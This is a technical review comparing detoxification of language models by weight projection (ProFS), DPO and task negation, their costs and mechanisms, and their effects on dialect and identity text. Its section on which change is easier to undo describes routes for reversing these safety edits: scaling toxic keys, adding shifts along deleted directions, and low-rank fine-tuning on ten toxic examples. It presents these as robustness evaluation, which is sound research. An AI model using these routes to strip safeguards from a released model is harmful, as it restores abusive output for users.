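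The paper also presents ProFS as the only noise-robust method among those it compares, but the comparison with DExperts is unfair. For DExperts, "noise" meant swapping the expert with the anti-expert, which raised toxicity to 88%. That is like reversing every label, whereas the test for DPO and ProFS reversed only half. ProFS should also be robust to a full reversal, but the 88% mostly shows that DExperts can raise toxicity as effectively as it lowers it.

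### The data behind the pairs

Five hundred pairs sounds like a small amount of data, but Lee and colleagues needed far more to make them. They first trained a probe on Jigsaw's collection of 561,808 comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then took openings from Wikipedia and had GPT-2 continue each one twice, once normally and once with PPLM using the probe to push the text towards toxicity. (Uppaal and colleagues describe the non-toxic halves as Wikipedia text, but GPT-2 wrote those continuations as well.)

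PPLM is also slow. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per text, and at that rate 500 toxic continuations would take about two hours and all 24,576 about four days. Lee and colleagues have released their pairs, so nobody has to repeat this work for English toxicity, but another language or another kind of harm would need new pairs. If 50 pairs are enough, a person could write them by hand, which is probably the biggest practical advantage of ProFS.

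Yang and colleagues used even less data in one experiment. They computed a toxic direction by averaging GPT-2's stored vectors for five swear words and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They ranked the value vectors by how closely they matched this direction and, during generation, changed the coefficients of just over half of them by 1% to push the output away from toxicity. They compared this with the same procedure using a probe trained on the Jigsaw comments.

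| Model | Unedited | Ten words | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.282 | 0.203 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.239 | 0.125 |

Using ten words achieved 70% to 77% of the toxicity reduction achieved with half a million labelled comments. Both versions had the drawback of lowering the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text. The method changes activations while the model runs, not its weights, but the result suggests why ProFS needs so few pairs. Much of what Detoxify measures on these prompts is swearing, and a model's swear words are easy to locate. Veiled hostility has no such obvious vocabulary and may need many more examples.

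### Data and computation for negation

Negation needs only toxic comments, which are easier to collect than the matched pairs used in preference tuning. But Zhang and colleagues used more than 32,000 toxic comments on GPT-2, and for Alpaca-LoRA they also had to produce an instruction for each comment.

Negation may not need this many examples. DExperts was effective with about 650 comments for each of its two extra models, but it subtracts output scores instead of weights, so negation might need more than 650.

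We can compare the compute each method uses by counting forward passes. Training on a text takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, because calculating the gradient takes about twice as much as the forward pass. DPO trains on both texts in a pair and also runs both through the frozen copy, which is equivalent to eight forward passes per pair. ProFS needs two. The table applies these estimates to the experiments, ignoring differences in model size and text length.

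| Method | Material | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ProFS | 500 pairs, once | 1,000 |
| DPO, Lee and colleagues | about 6,000 pairs | 48,000 |
| Negation | 32,000 toxic comments, five times | 480,000 |
| DPO, Yang and colleagues | 24,576 pairs, up to five times | up to 980,000 |

Negation therefore doesn't save as much computation over preference tuning as projection does. A LoRA adapter reduces the memory needed for training, but each toxic comment still requires a forward and backward pass through the model.

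Uppaal and colleagues timed ProFS and DPO on 500 pairs with GPT-2 medium, using the same graphics card. ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. They used about the same amount of graphics memory (9.6 and 10.0 gigabytes), but ProFS used about twice as much system memory. DPO took only about three minutes, so at this scale the time saved matters less than the data saved.

None of these figures include the data used to choose settings. Ilharco and colleagues' perplexity rule for choosing λ in negation requires only ordinary text, with no toxicity labels. Yang and colleagues also used measures of general language quality to choose each model's penalty, which kept DPO from changing the model too much.

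For ProFS, choosing k and the first edited layer takes more data than the 50 or 500 pairs. Uppaal and colleagues seem to have compared layer ranges on the same 1,199 prompts that they used for the final results, which would make the reported toxicity slightly too low. Their online summary describes using human judgement instead of data, by keeping the directions whose best-matching words look toxic, but someone has to check those words for every model.

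Reusing the published settings is not straightforward either, because the paper's main text gives layer 15 as the first edited layer for Mistral and OPT, while an appendix gives layer 20.

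## Do weight projection and preference tuning work in the same way?

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a "denoised" version of a single DPO step, and the first DPO gradient does overlap with the toxic subspace more than chance would predict. But a fully trained DPO model seems to reduce toxicity differently from projection. Projection deletes an output direction from the edited weights for every input, while DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged and shifts the model's activations so that these vectors contribute less to its output. Some ways of undoing DPO should therefore fail against projection, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

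### The first DPO step in a simple model

To connect the methods, Uppaal and colleagues replace the network with a single matrix W. If x is the state before a token and e_y is the stored vector for token y, the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(e_y · Wx).

At the start of training, both log-ratios in DPO's loss are zero for every pair, and the slope of −log σ at 0 is −½. The gradient is therefore

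−(β/2) × average of [∇ log π(non-toxic text) − ∇ log π(toxic text)]

For one token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to W is (e_y − ē)xᵀ, where ē is the average of all the stored vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Uppaal and colleagues leave out ē, arguing that it cancels between the two texts. They also write β instead of β/2, which changes only the size of the step. With t for toxic and n for non-toxic, the gradient over N pairs becomes

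(β/2N) × Σ ( e_t x_tᵀ − e_n x_nᵀ )

This is a difference between toxic and non-toxic states, each multiplied by the vector of the word that follows it. ProFS starts from the plain difference, x_t − x_n, so the two look closely related.

However, this cancellation is doubtful. Because ē depends on the state, it cancels only when both texts continue from the same state, as they do at the first token after a shared prompt. But there x_t and x_n are the same state x, so the gradient reduces to (e_t − e_n)xᵀ, which contains a difference between words but not between states. The states differ only from the second token on, where the ē terms no longer cancel exactly.

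### Why averaging needs more pairs

The next step is to substitute the factor model, in which a toxic state is a⁺μ + Bf + Ch + u⁺ and its non-toxic partner is a⁻μ + Ch + u⁻. Each pair then contributes

(a⁺e_t − a⁻e_n)μᵀ + e_t(Bf)ᵀ + (e_t − e_n)(Ch)ᵀ + noise

The second term contains the toxic part, Bf. The first contains the frequent-word direction, and the third contains the context. ProFS removes both of these before identifying toxic directions, by subtracting one state from the other and then centring the differences. DPO's gradient keeps them because it multiplies the two states by different word vectors before subtracting. In that gradient, the context term shrinks only as contexts from different pairs cancel out.

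Suppose the context term is three times as large as the toxic term and equally likely to point either way. Averaging over N pairs reduces the context term to about 3/√N times the toxic term, so the two are about equal at 9 pairs, and the context term is about a tenth as large at 900. If both members of each pair have exactly the same context, subtracting their states removes the context term even with a single pair.

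SVD explains only part of the difference. Uppaal and colleagues attribute the difference to SVD because, they say, it extracts the subspace directly instead of averaging. But in the simplest case, the error in their bound for SVD also shrinks no faster than 1/√N. If every pair had the same toxic part and correct labels, a plain average of the state differences would find that part about as well as SVD. SVD helps when the toxic parts vary so much that they partly cancel in an average. Much of the "denoising" seems to come from the subtraction and centring done before SVD.

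### The toxic subspace is on the wrong side

In the toxic term, e_t(Bf)ᵀ, the toxic directions are on the right. When this matrix multiplies a state, the right-hand factor determines what it responds to in the input, and the left-hand factor determines what it adds to the output. In the toy model, DPO therefore changes how W responds to toxicity in its input. The matching edit would be W(I − P), but ProFS uses (I − P)W, which acts on the output.

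The two edits can have very different effects. Suppose the matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the first number of each state measures toxicity.

| Edit | Output for toxic state (1, 1) | Output for harmless state (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 7) | (1, 4) |
| (I − P)W, as in ProFS | (0, 7) | (0, 4) |
| W(I − P), as the toy model suggests | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

The ProFS edit removes the toxic direction from the matrix's output, but that output still depends on whether the input was toxic. The other edit removes this dependence, but the output can still have a component along the toxic direction.

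In a real feed-forward block, the toxic directions couldn't be on the input side. GPT-2 medium's value matrix takes 4,096 coefficients as input and outputs 1,024 numbers, and a toxic direction is as long as the output. So the derivation supports the claim that both methods use differences between toxic and non-toxic text, but it doesn't show that ProFS approximates a DPO step.

### How much of the gradient is in the toxic subspace?

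Uppaal and colleagues also compared the two on an actual network. They computed the first-step DPO gradient G for each layer's value matrix, using 8, 32 and 128 pairs, and measured the share of it inside the toxic subspace:

‖PG‖ / ‖G‖

Here the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The baseline replaced G with random matrices and averaged the results over ten draws. With two toxic directions out of 1,024, this should give about √(2/1024), or 0.04. The real gradients overlapped with the subspace substantially more than the random matrices. The overlap was greater in later layers. It also grew with the number of pairs, as expected if averaging removes noise.

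The ratio compares lengths, so it can overstate how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. A ratio of 0.3, for example, would mean that 9% of the gradient's squared length was in the subspace.

This test measures overlap on the output side, since P multiplies G from the left, and there is a simpler reason than the factor model to expect some overlap there. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's gradient with respect to the final state points along the difference between the stored vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. When the rejected token is a swear word, that difference includes the swear word's vector, and the leading ProFS directions also decode to swear words. The overlap should be strongest in the last layers, whose outputs reach the final state most directly. A subspace built from the stored vectors of a few swear words would be a more demanding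 baseline than random matrices.

### Why a similar first step can lead somewhere else

Even if the overlap were large, the two methods could change different value vectors. A block's output is m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ is the activation of value vector vᵢ. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for vᵢ is mᵢδ. DPO therefore changes each value vector in proportion to its activation, whereas projection changes it in proportion to its component along the toxic directions.

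The three value vectors in the earlier ProFS example had toxic parts of 5, 0 and −4. Suppose one text gives them coefficients of 0.5, 2 and −0.1, and each gradient step subtracts 0.1 times each vector's coefficient from its toxic part.

| Value vector | Coefficient | Original toxic part | After projection | After seven gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes insults | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 4.65 |
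| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Discourages insults | −0.1 | −4 | 0 | −3.93 |
| Block's toxic output | | 2.9 | 0 | −0.08 |

Both methods remove nearly all the toxic output for this text. Gradient descent does so mainly by changing the ordinary vector, which is very active here, and leaves the insult-promoting vector almost intact. If another text gives the three vectors coefficients of 2, 0.1 and 0, the original block's toxic output is 10. Projection reduces it to 0, but the seven gradient steps reduce it only to 9.16.

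Real DPO trains on many texts and changes every layer, so it should generalise better than it does in this example. But the example shows how DPO can suppress toxicity without removing its source. It also shows a weakness of the overlap ratio, which ignores signs. The gradient steps move the third vector slightly towards toxicity, and the ratio would count that movement as agreement with projection.

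### What each layer contributes

In a second comparison, Uppaal and colleagues replaced layers 11 to L of the original GPT-2 medium with those of a fully trained DPO model, raising L from 11 to 24, and tracked the tokens whose probabilities changed most. They then did the same with ProFS edits. In both cases, toxic tokens became less likely and frequent tokens more likely, and each extra layer added to the effect. ProFS had a stronger effect in the later layers. With either method, changing layers one at a time and adding up the effects gave nearly the same result as changing them all together.

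This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Any method that reduces toxicity has to make toxic words less likely, which makes other words more likely. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so small changes in different layers would add up in roughly this way whatever caused them.

### DPO goes around the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues found in January 2024 that DPO training barely changed the weights of GPT-2 medium. Each set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, including the value vectors that promoted insults and swear words. But the average activation coefficients of those vectors fell on the 1,199 challenge prompts, so they added less to the output.

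The researchers traced the fall to an offset, a fairly consistent shift of the residual stream away from the keys that activate toxic vectors. The offset came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction from the offset, but they still contributed to it because the block's non-linear function gives inactive vectors a slightly negative coefficient, which reverses the direction of their change.

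Projection and DPO both leave most weights nearly unchanged, so cosine similarity to the original weights does little to distinguish the methods. Deleting two of the 1,024 dimensions from a value vector with no special tendency to be toxic leaves its cosine similarity to the original at about 0.999. The methods differ on the toxic vectors. Projection would lower the similarity to 0.87 for a vector with half its length in the deleted subspace, whereas DPO left even the most toxic vectors above 0.99.

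Lee and colleagues then showed how easily the change could be undone. They picked seven toxic value vectors and multiplied their keys by ten.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven keys scaled up | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as enlarging the region in which the toxic vectors are active. But multiplying a key by ten doesn't change whether it matches a state positively or negatively. Apart from the effect of a bias term, it mainly makes active vectors about ten times as strong. Duan and colleagues found that a tenfold boost to toxic vectors also increases toxicity in models that have had no DPO training. The almost exact return of toxicity to 0.453 may therefore be partly a coincidence. Scaling the same seven keys in the original GPT-2 would show how much of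 the rise comes from reversing DPO and how much from the boost itself. The experiment shows that the toxic vectors still work after DPO. A later version of the study adds Llama-2-7B.

### Most of the effect comes from other neurons

Yang and colleagues accept that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, but they found that reducing their activation explains little of the drop in toxicity. They used activation patching, which copies some activations from one model into another to isolate their effect. They ran the original model but set the coefficients of chosen neurons (each neuron being one key with its value vector) to their average values in the DPO model.

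Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. All the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so the rest of the effect had to come from small changes spread across the network.

Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron wrote along the probe's toxic direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less after training, and the others wrote more. These opposing changes mostly cancel, leaving a net reduction.

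They sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient is positive or negative. In the made-up numbers below, every value vector extends 2 units towards or away from toxicity.

| Value vector points | Coefficient, before → after | Toxic contribution, before → after | Share in GPT-2 | Share in larger models |
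|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 0.50 → 0.45 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 7% | 25–30% |
| Towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.2 → −0.3 | 39% | 20–24% |
| Away from toxicity | 0.50 → 0.55 | −1.0 → −1.1 | 3% | 20–25% |
| Away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 51% | 25–30% |

The vectors in the fourth group point away from toxicity, but their negative coefficients reverse them, so they add a little toxicity to the output. DPO moves these coefficients closer to zero. This group is the largest in GPT-2 because 87% of its neurons have negative coefficients on average, compared with about half in the larger models.

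Yang and colleagues then patched the groups one after another.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also away, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also towards, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
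| Full DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models. It can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that became more toxic. Patching only those neurons raised GPT-2's toxicity to 0.853. Patching all four groups also reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text in every case, from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

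These results show that DPO's effect is spread across far more neurons than Lee and colleagues first suggested, but they are weaker evidence for four distinct mechanisms. Two signs can combine in only four ways, so any neuron that writes less toxicity has to fall into one of the four groups. Because its value vector barely changed, its group almost determines which way its coefficient moved. In the three larger models, each group has roughly a quarter of the neurons, about what random signs would produce. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how toxic a value vector was and how far its coefficient shifted.

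They repeated the analysis with a toxic subspace of three directions in GPT-2 medium and got similar results. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons wrote less along some directions and more along others. Three coin flips give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time, so DPO's changes to individual neurons along these directions look like chance. A projection would instead remove the component along all three directions from every vector.

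### Do the small changes add up to one shift?

Raina and colleagues describe DPO much more simply, as a shift of the final state in nearly the same direction for every prompt. They trained Llama models on general preference data and compared their final states with those of the original models. The shift on a typical prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. Adding multiples of a preference direction to the original model's states made its answers more like the DPO model's, up to a point. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's states nearly restored the original behavior.

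They present this partly as a consequence of DPO's algebra, because the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities is linear in the final state. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this doesn't imply a common direction, since each pair of tokens has its own difference vector. The consistency is an experimental finding from preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness in general.

There is some evidence that weight projection and preference tuning work in the same way for toxicity. Yang and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of the toxicity probe from the last layer's state at every token. This alone achieved 50% (Mistral) to 94% (Gemma) of DPO's toxicity reduction, with somewhat higher perplexity. A single shift can therefore reproduce much of DPO's effect, even if DPO itself makes thousands of small changes to neurons. Those changes all add to the same residual stream, where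 the opposing parts cancel and the common part remains.

A shift and a projection treat texts differently. Suppose three texts have values of 1, 3 and 6 along a toxic axis.

| Text | Original | After a shift of −4 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Rude | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Abusive | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The shift preserves the differences between texts, so adding 4 restores the original values. Projection gives all three texts the same value, so adding a constant cannot restore the differences. In practice, ProFS projects only the output of the edited blocks.

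### A direct comparison on Mistral

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares DPO with a weight edit called DINM on Mistral-7B. DINM finds the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most, then updates that layer's value matrix with a few gradient steps on a single harmful request and a safe reply, rather than with a projection.

DPO barely changed that matrix's toxicity, as measured by a probe, but it shifted the activations flowing into the matrix. DINM reduced the matrix's toxicity by 2.72% without shifting those activations. The researchers conclude that DPO bypasses toxic regions while DINM partly erases them, though they call this mechanism hypothetical.

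The absence of a shift was inevitable because DINM changes only one matrix, which can't alter what earlier parts of the model feed into it for the same text. The 2.72% reduction also seems too small to explain DINM's results. On the paper's own test of resistance to harmful requests, the model's score rose from 48% to 97%, compared with 94% for DPO. DINM also adds an instruction to the end of each user's request, and in a related test, that instruction produced about half of the improvement without any change to the weights. The comparison supports the bypass account of DPO, but it provides little evidence about whether erasing toxicity works better.

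### Which change is easier to undo?

Lee and colleagues ended their study by asking whether toxic regions could be eliminated instead of bypassed. ProFS attempts to eliminate them, and Duan and colleagues argue that a model remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts if those regions stay in place. How much harder projection is to reverse than preference tuning probably depends on the attack.

Scaling up toxic keys should work less well after projection, because an edited value vector can't write along the deleted directions no matter how active it becomes. But three of the seven top toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues list for GPT-2 medium are in layers 12 and 13. ProFS probably edits only layers 15 to 24, so those three would keep their full effect.

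Subtracting the average shift should also be less effective, for the reason given in the last table. Someone could still push every state towards toxicity by adding a constant along a deleted direction. They could find these directions from the edited weights, because the value matrix always outputs zero along them.

Fine-tuning is the most serious threat. The ProFS edit to GPT-2 medium has rank 2, so a LoRA adapter of the same rank is large enough to reverse it completely. The edit removes two numbers for each of the 4,096 value vectors in each layer, or about 82,000 numbers over ten layers. Whether fine-tuning would recover them quickly is an open question, but nothing in the projection prevents it. With either method, anyone who has the original weights can use those instead.

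Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant recent tests in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, REPO, trains a model so that a small classifier can't distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the model's internal states, while keeping the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's. They tried to restore toxicity in GPT-2 and Gemma 2B by fine-tuning on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. They also tried projecting out the average difference between the detoxified and original models' states, and searching for adversarial prompts.

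Sepahvand and colleagues report that light fine-tuning easily undoes DPO and that REPO is more robust. But some of the less robust baselines also worked on internal states, so changing a model's internals doesn't guarantee a lasting result. None of the baselines was a weight projection such as ProFS or GloSS.

A fair test of whether ProFS is harder to reverse than DPO would start from one original model and adjust both methods until they had the same toxicity and perplexity. Researchers would then scale the same keys, subtract each method's average shift, and fine-tune on the same 10 toxic examples, recording toxicity after every update. They would run the same attacks on the original model as a control. If the projected model took many more updates than the DPO model to recover its toxicity, that would be good evidence that deletion is harder to reverse than a bypass. If both recovered after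 a handful of updates, the difference in mechanism would matter little to anyone releasing a model's weights.

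## Does the edit also remove language about minorities and their dialects?

The edit could remove this language, but nobody seems to have tested negation or projection for this. Earlier detoxification methods, which relied on similar data, worsened models more on text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups than on other text. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. If an edit makes a model worse at handling the dialect, the model will serve these speakers less well, and the usual tests of damage would probably miss it.

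### How identity and dialect get into the data

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe two biases in collections of toxic comments, drawing on earlier work by Dixon and colleagues (2018) and Sap and colleagues (2019). The first is sampling bias. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in ordinary ones. The second is annotation bias. Raters who don't know African American English often label harmless sentences in it as rude.

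Classifiers learn both biases from the ratings. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective API scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English (the variety associated with white Americans). They report no human ratings of the tweets, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in how often these tweets contain insults or swearing.

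Civil Comments is the usual source of toxic text for negation. A comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who called it toxic, and Ilharco and colleagues used only comments that scored above 0.8. A few raters who misread a dialect can't raise a comment's score above 0.8, so annotation bias should matter less than it would with a lower threshold. Sampling bias remains even if every label is correct.

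Suppose a group's name makes up 0.1% of the words the original model writes and 0.5% of the words the toxic copy writes. If log-probabilities changed linearly with the weights, subtracting the task vector at λ = 0.5 would divide the name's probability by √5, leaving about 0.045%. At λ = 1 it would be 0.02%. The real effect depends on context. If the toxic copy learned to use the name only in insults, the subtraction might leave the name's probability in harmless sentences largely unchanged.

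ProFS uses pairs of texts, each made up of a Wikipedia opening and a machine-made toxic version. Neither half is likely to contain much dialect. But PPLM wrote the toxic halves guided by a probe trained on Jigsaw's comments, so they may contain anything the probe associates with toxicity. In one pair printed by Uppaal and colleagues, the harmless text describes a television advertisement featuring Donald Trump Jr. In the toxic version, the advertisement features Snoop Dogg, a Black rapper, and the text includes a sexual insult. One pair proves little, but it shows how the two halves can differ in the identity of the people they mention as well as in abuse.

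The word lists for GPT-2 medium also suggest that the edit may remove some of this language. The second deleted direction promotes informal words like "kinda", and informal language often overlaps with dialect in online text. In another sample of pairs, the fourth direction decoded to "religions" and "ideologies". ProFS keeps that direction in GPT-2 medium but may delete a similar one in larger models, where it removes ten directions per layer.

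The number of deleted directions could matter a lot. Suppose each state has two numbers, one for abuse and one for mentions of a minority group. One toxic sentence differs from its partner by (4, 2) because it insults the group, and another differs by (4, 0). SVD returns a first direction of about (0.97, 0.26) and a second of about (−0.26, 0.97). The table shows what happens to a harmless value vector that promotes the group's name.

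| Directions deleted | Value vector |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) |
| One | (−0.74, 2.80) |
| Two | (0, 0) |

Deleting the first direction reduces the vector's effect on the group's name by only 7%. Deleting the second removes the remaining 93%, although that direction is only weakly related to abuse.

In their work on BERT, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji anticipated that the classifier choosing which words to blank out might pick the names of protected groups. They therefore used a classifier that Dixon and colleagues had trained on more balanced data, with extra harmless mentions of those groups. They did not test whether the resulting subspace still contained information about identity or dialect.

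GloSS uses bad-word lists to choose directions. A direction that promotes slurs may also promote neutral names for the same groups, and GloSS would still select it. Welbl and colleagues raise a related concern about C4, a large collection of web pages that its creators filtered with a keyword list. Such a filter also discards pages that use the listed words harmlessly.

### What earlier methods did to dialect and identity text

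The best measurements of this harm date from 2021 and don't cover weight subtraction or projection. Xu and colleagues used the Civil Comments dataset to detoxify GPT-2 medium in four ways. They fine-tuned it on non-toxic comments, steered its internal states with PPLM, combined its predictions with those of a second model (a method called GeDi), and filtered its outputs with a classifier.

For dialect, they used harmless tweets in African American English and their equivalents in White-aligned English. For identity, they collected 1,000 harmless tweets containing any of 26 words such as "lesbian", "Latino" and "Muslim". They measured perplexity for every method except output filtering, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

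Perplexity rose more on the dialect and identity tweets than on those in White-aligned English. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 4.3 on the identity tweets and 2.1 on the White-aligned ones. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English was about 3 for the original model and almost 400 at GeDi's strongest tested setting. That setting is extreme, but the trend matters for negation, where λ controls the strength of the edit.

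Crowdworkers then compared how the original and detoxified models continued 50 half-tweets in each dialect. Every detoxified model strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English. The workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, which is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the gap could come from training on news comments and testing on tweets, if tweets in African American English differ more from the training text than other tweets do. The closest match between their methods and the negation experiments is fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which Ilharco and colleagues used as a control.

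Welbl and colleagues used a larger model, with 1.4 billion weights, and mostly changed its training data. They trained it from scratch on C4, then trained new versions after removing pages whose Perspective score was above a chosen threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. They measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, and on tweets in the two dialects.

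The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups, it raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best. It also raised the loss more for African American English, which started at 5.53, than for White-aligned English, which started at 4.77.

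Xu and colleagues probably underestimate how much detoxification harms performance on dialect. They used Perspective API to exclude toxic tweets, which would also have excluded harmless dialect tweets that Perspective wrongly flags, and detoxification may harm performance most on those. Welbl and colleagues probably overestimate the harm. They don't report excluding toxic tweets, so some of the extra loss on African American English may come from abusive text, where higher loss is intended.

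The same classifier bias can make detoxification look better or worse than it is. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs after the strictest filtering. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. If Detoxify has a similar bias, an edited model could lower its toxicity score by not mentioning gay people.

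### Can detoxification increase social bias?

A model can also remain fluent about every group but treat some worse than others. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, report that detoxified models can show more of this social bias. They took 175 prompts containing gender words from RealToxicityPrompts, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and measured how much GPT-2 Large's outputs differed between the two versions in perplexity, toxicity and regard (how respectfully a text portrays someone).

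| Method | Perplexity gap | Regard gap | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 0.81 | 20.6 |
| Non-toxic fine-tuning | 6.35 | 0.77 | 25.1 |
| PPLM | 10.46 | 0.73 | 27.4 |
| DExperts | 6.26 | 0.87 | 20.0 |
| Joint method | 3.10 | 0.24 | 15.4 |

All three detoxification methods widened the perplexity gap, but only DExperts widened the gap in regard, and by very little. DExperts is the most relevant to negation because it subtracts a toxic model's output scores. Its gaps are all close to the original model's. The test used 175 prompt pairs and had no error bars, so the small differences are weak evidence.

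The last row shows the researchers' own method, which adjusts a few of the model's weights during generation to reduce toxicity and gender differences together. It narrowed all three gaps, so lower toxicity doesn't have to come with more bias. This experiment didn't test negation or projection either.

### Recent work on dialect and weight edits

The tests of weight edits closest to this question are the ToxiGen results for negation and DeVec. Those results measure how often the edited models wrote something toxic about social groups, but not whether the models could still write about those groups normally.

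*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) applies task vectors to Civil Comments and compares the results by gender and race. But its models classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, so the results can't show how subtracting a task vector changes the text a model generates.

Other recent work shows that language models handle dialect poorly even before any edit. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six chat models with 14 to 70 billion weights. They tended to prefer continuations in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", was among the strongest triggers of this preference.

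The researchers reduced this preference by shifting the models' activations along a "dialect direction". If one direction affects dialect that much, a projection that overlaps with it could do real harm.

Preference tuning isn't obviously safer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score texts during some kinds of preference tuning. The reward models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American English than on White-aligned English, and often scored the dialect lower. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but any bias in its preference pairs would affect it directly.

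One result may suggest the opposite. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with an "uncensored" version on questions in African American English. The uncensored model's explanations scored 11% higher on a readability scale, meaning they used simpler language. The researchers suggest that safety training may keep a model from simplifying its answers for dialect speakers. But the comparison seems to include only dialect questions, so the uncensored model may write more plainly for everyone.

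### Why WikiText perplexity can't reveal the loss

WikiText contains almost no African American English, and mentions of minority groups are a small share of its text. If one token in a thousand belongs to the affected kind of language, and an edit raises the loss on those tokens by 4, their perplexity increases about 55-fold, but the average loss rises by only 0.004. GPT-2 medium's overall perplexity would go from 29.7 to 29.8, a change that is easy to miss.

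The table shows how far the losses of Welbl and colleagues' filtered models can diverge between WikiText-103 and the web pages that Perspective scores as most toxic.

| Text | Unfiltered | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 2.87 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 3.14 |
| Most toxic pages | 2.62 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 3.52 |

At the mildest threshold, the loss on WikiText rose by 0.06, or about 6% in perplexity, while the loss on the toxic pages rose by 0.54. The filter is meant to raise the loss more on toxic text, but a large rise on dialect could be just as hard to detect from the WikiText figure.

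The perplexity test is even less informative for ProFS, because Uppaal and colleagues run it on WikiText-2, which also supplies the openings for their sentence pairs. Centring protects the average direction of the non-toxic sentences, so the test uses the kind of text that the method is best able to preserve.

### A test that could reveal it

A direct test would compare the model's loss on matched texts before and after the edit. For dialect, each harmless text in African American English needs an equivalent in standard English. Such pairs already exist: Xu and colleagues used matched tweets, and Mire and colleagues used both human-written and machine-translated dialect texts. For identity, researchers could write harmless sentences that differ only in the group mentioned. People who speak the dialect or belong to the group should decide which texts are harmless, because using a classifier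 would bring back the bias under study.

For each set of pairs, the quantity of interest is the extra damage to the minority text:

**extra damage = (loss after − loss before) on minority text − (loss after − loss before) on matched text**

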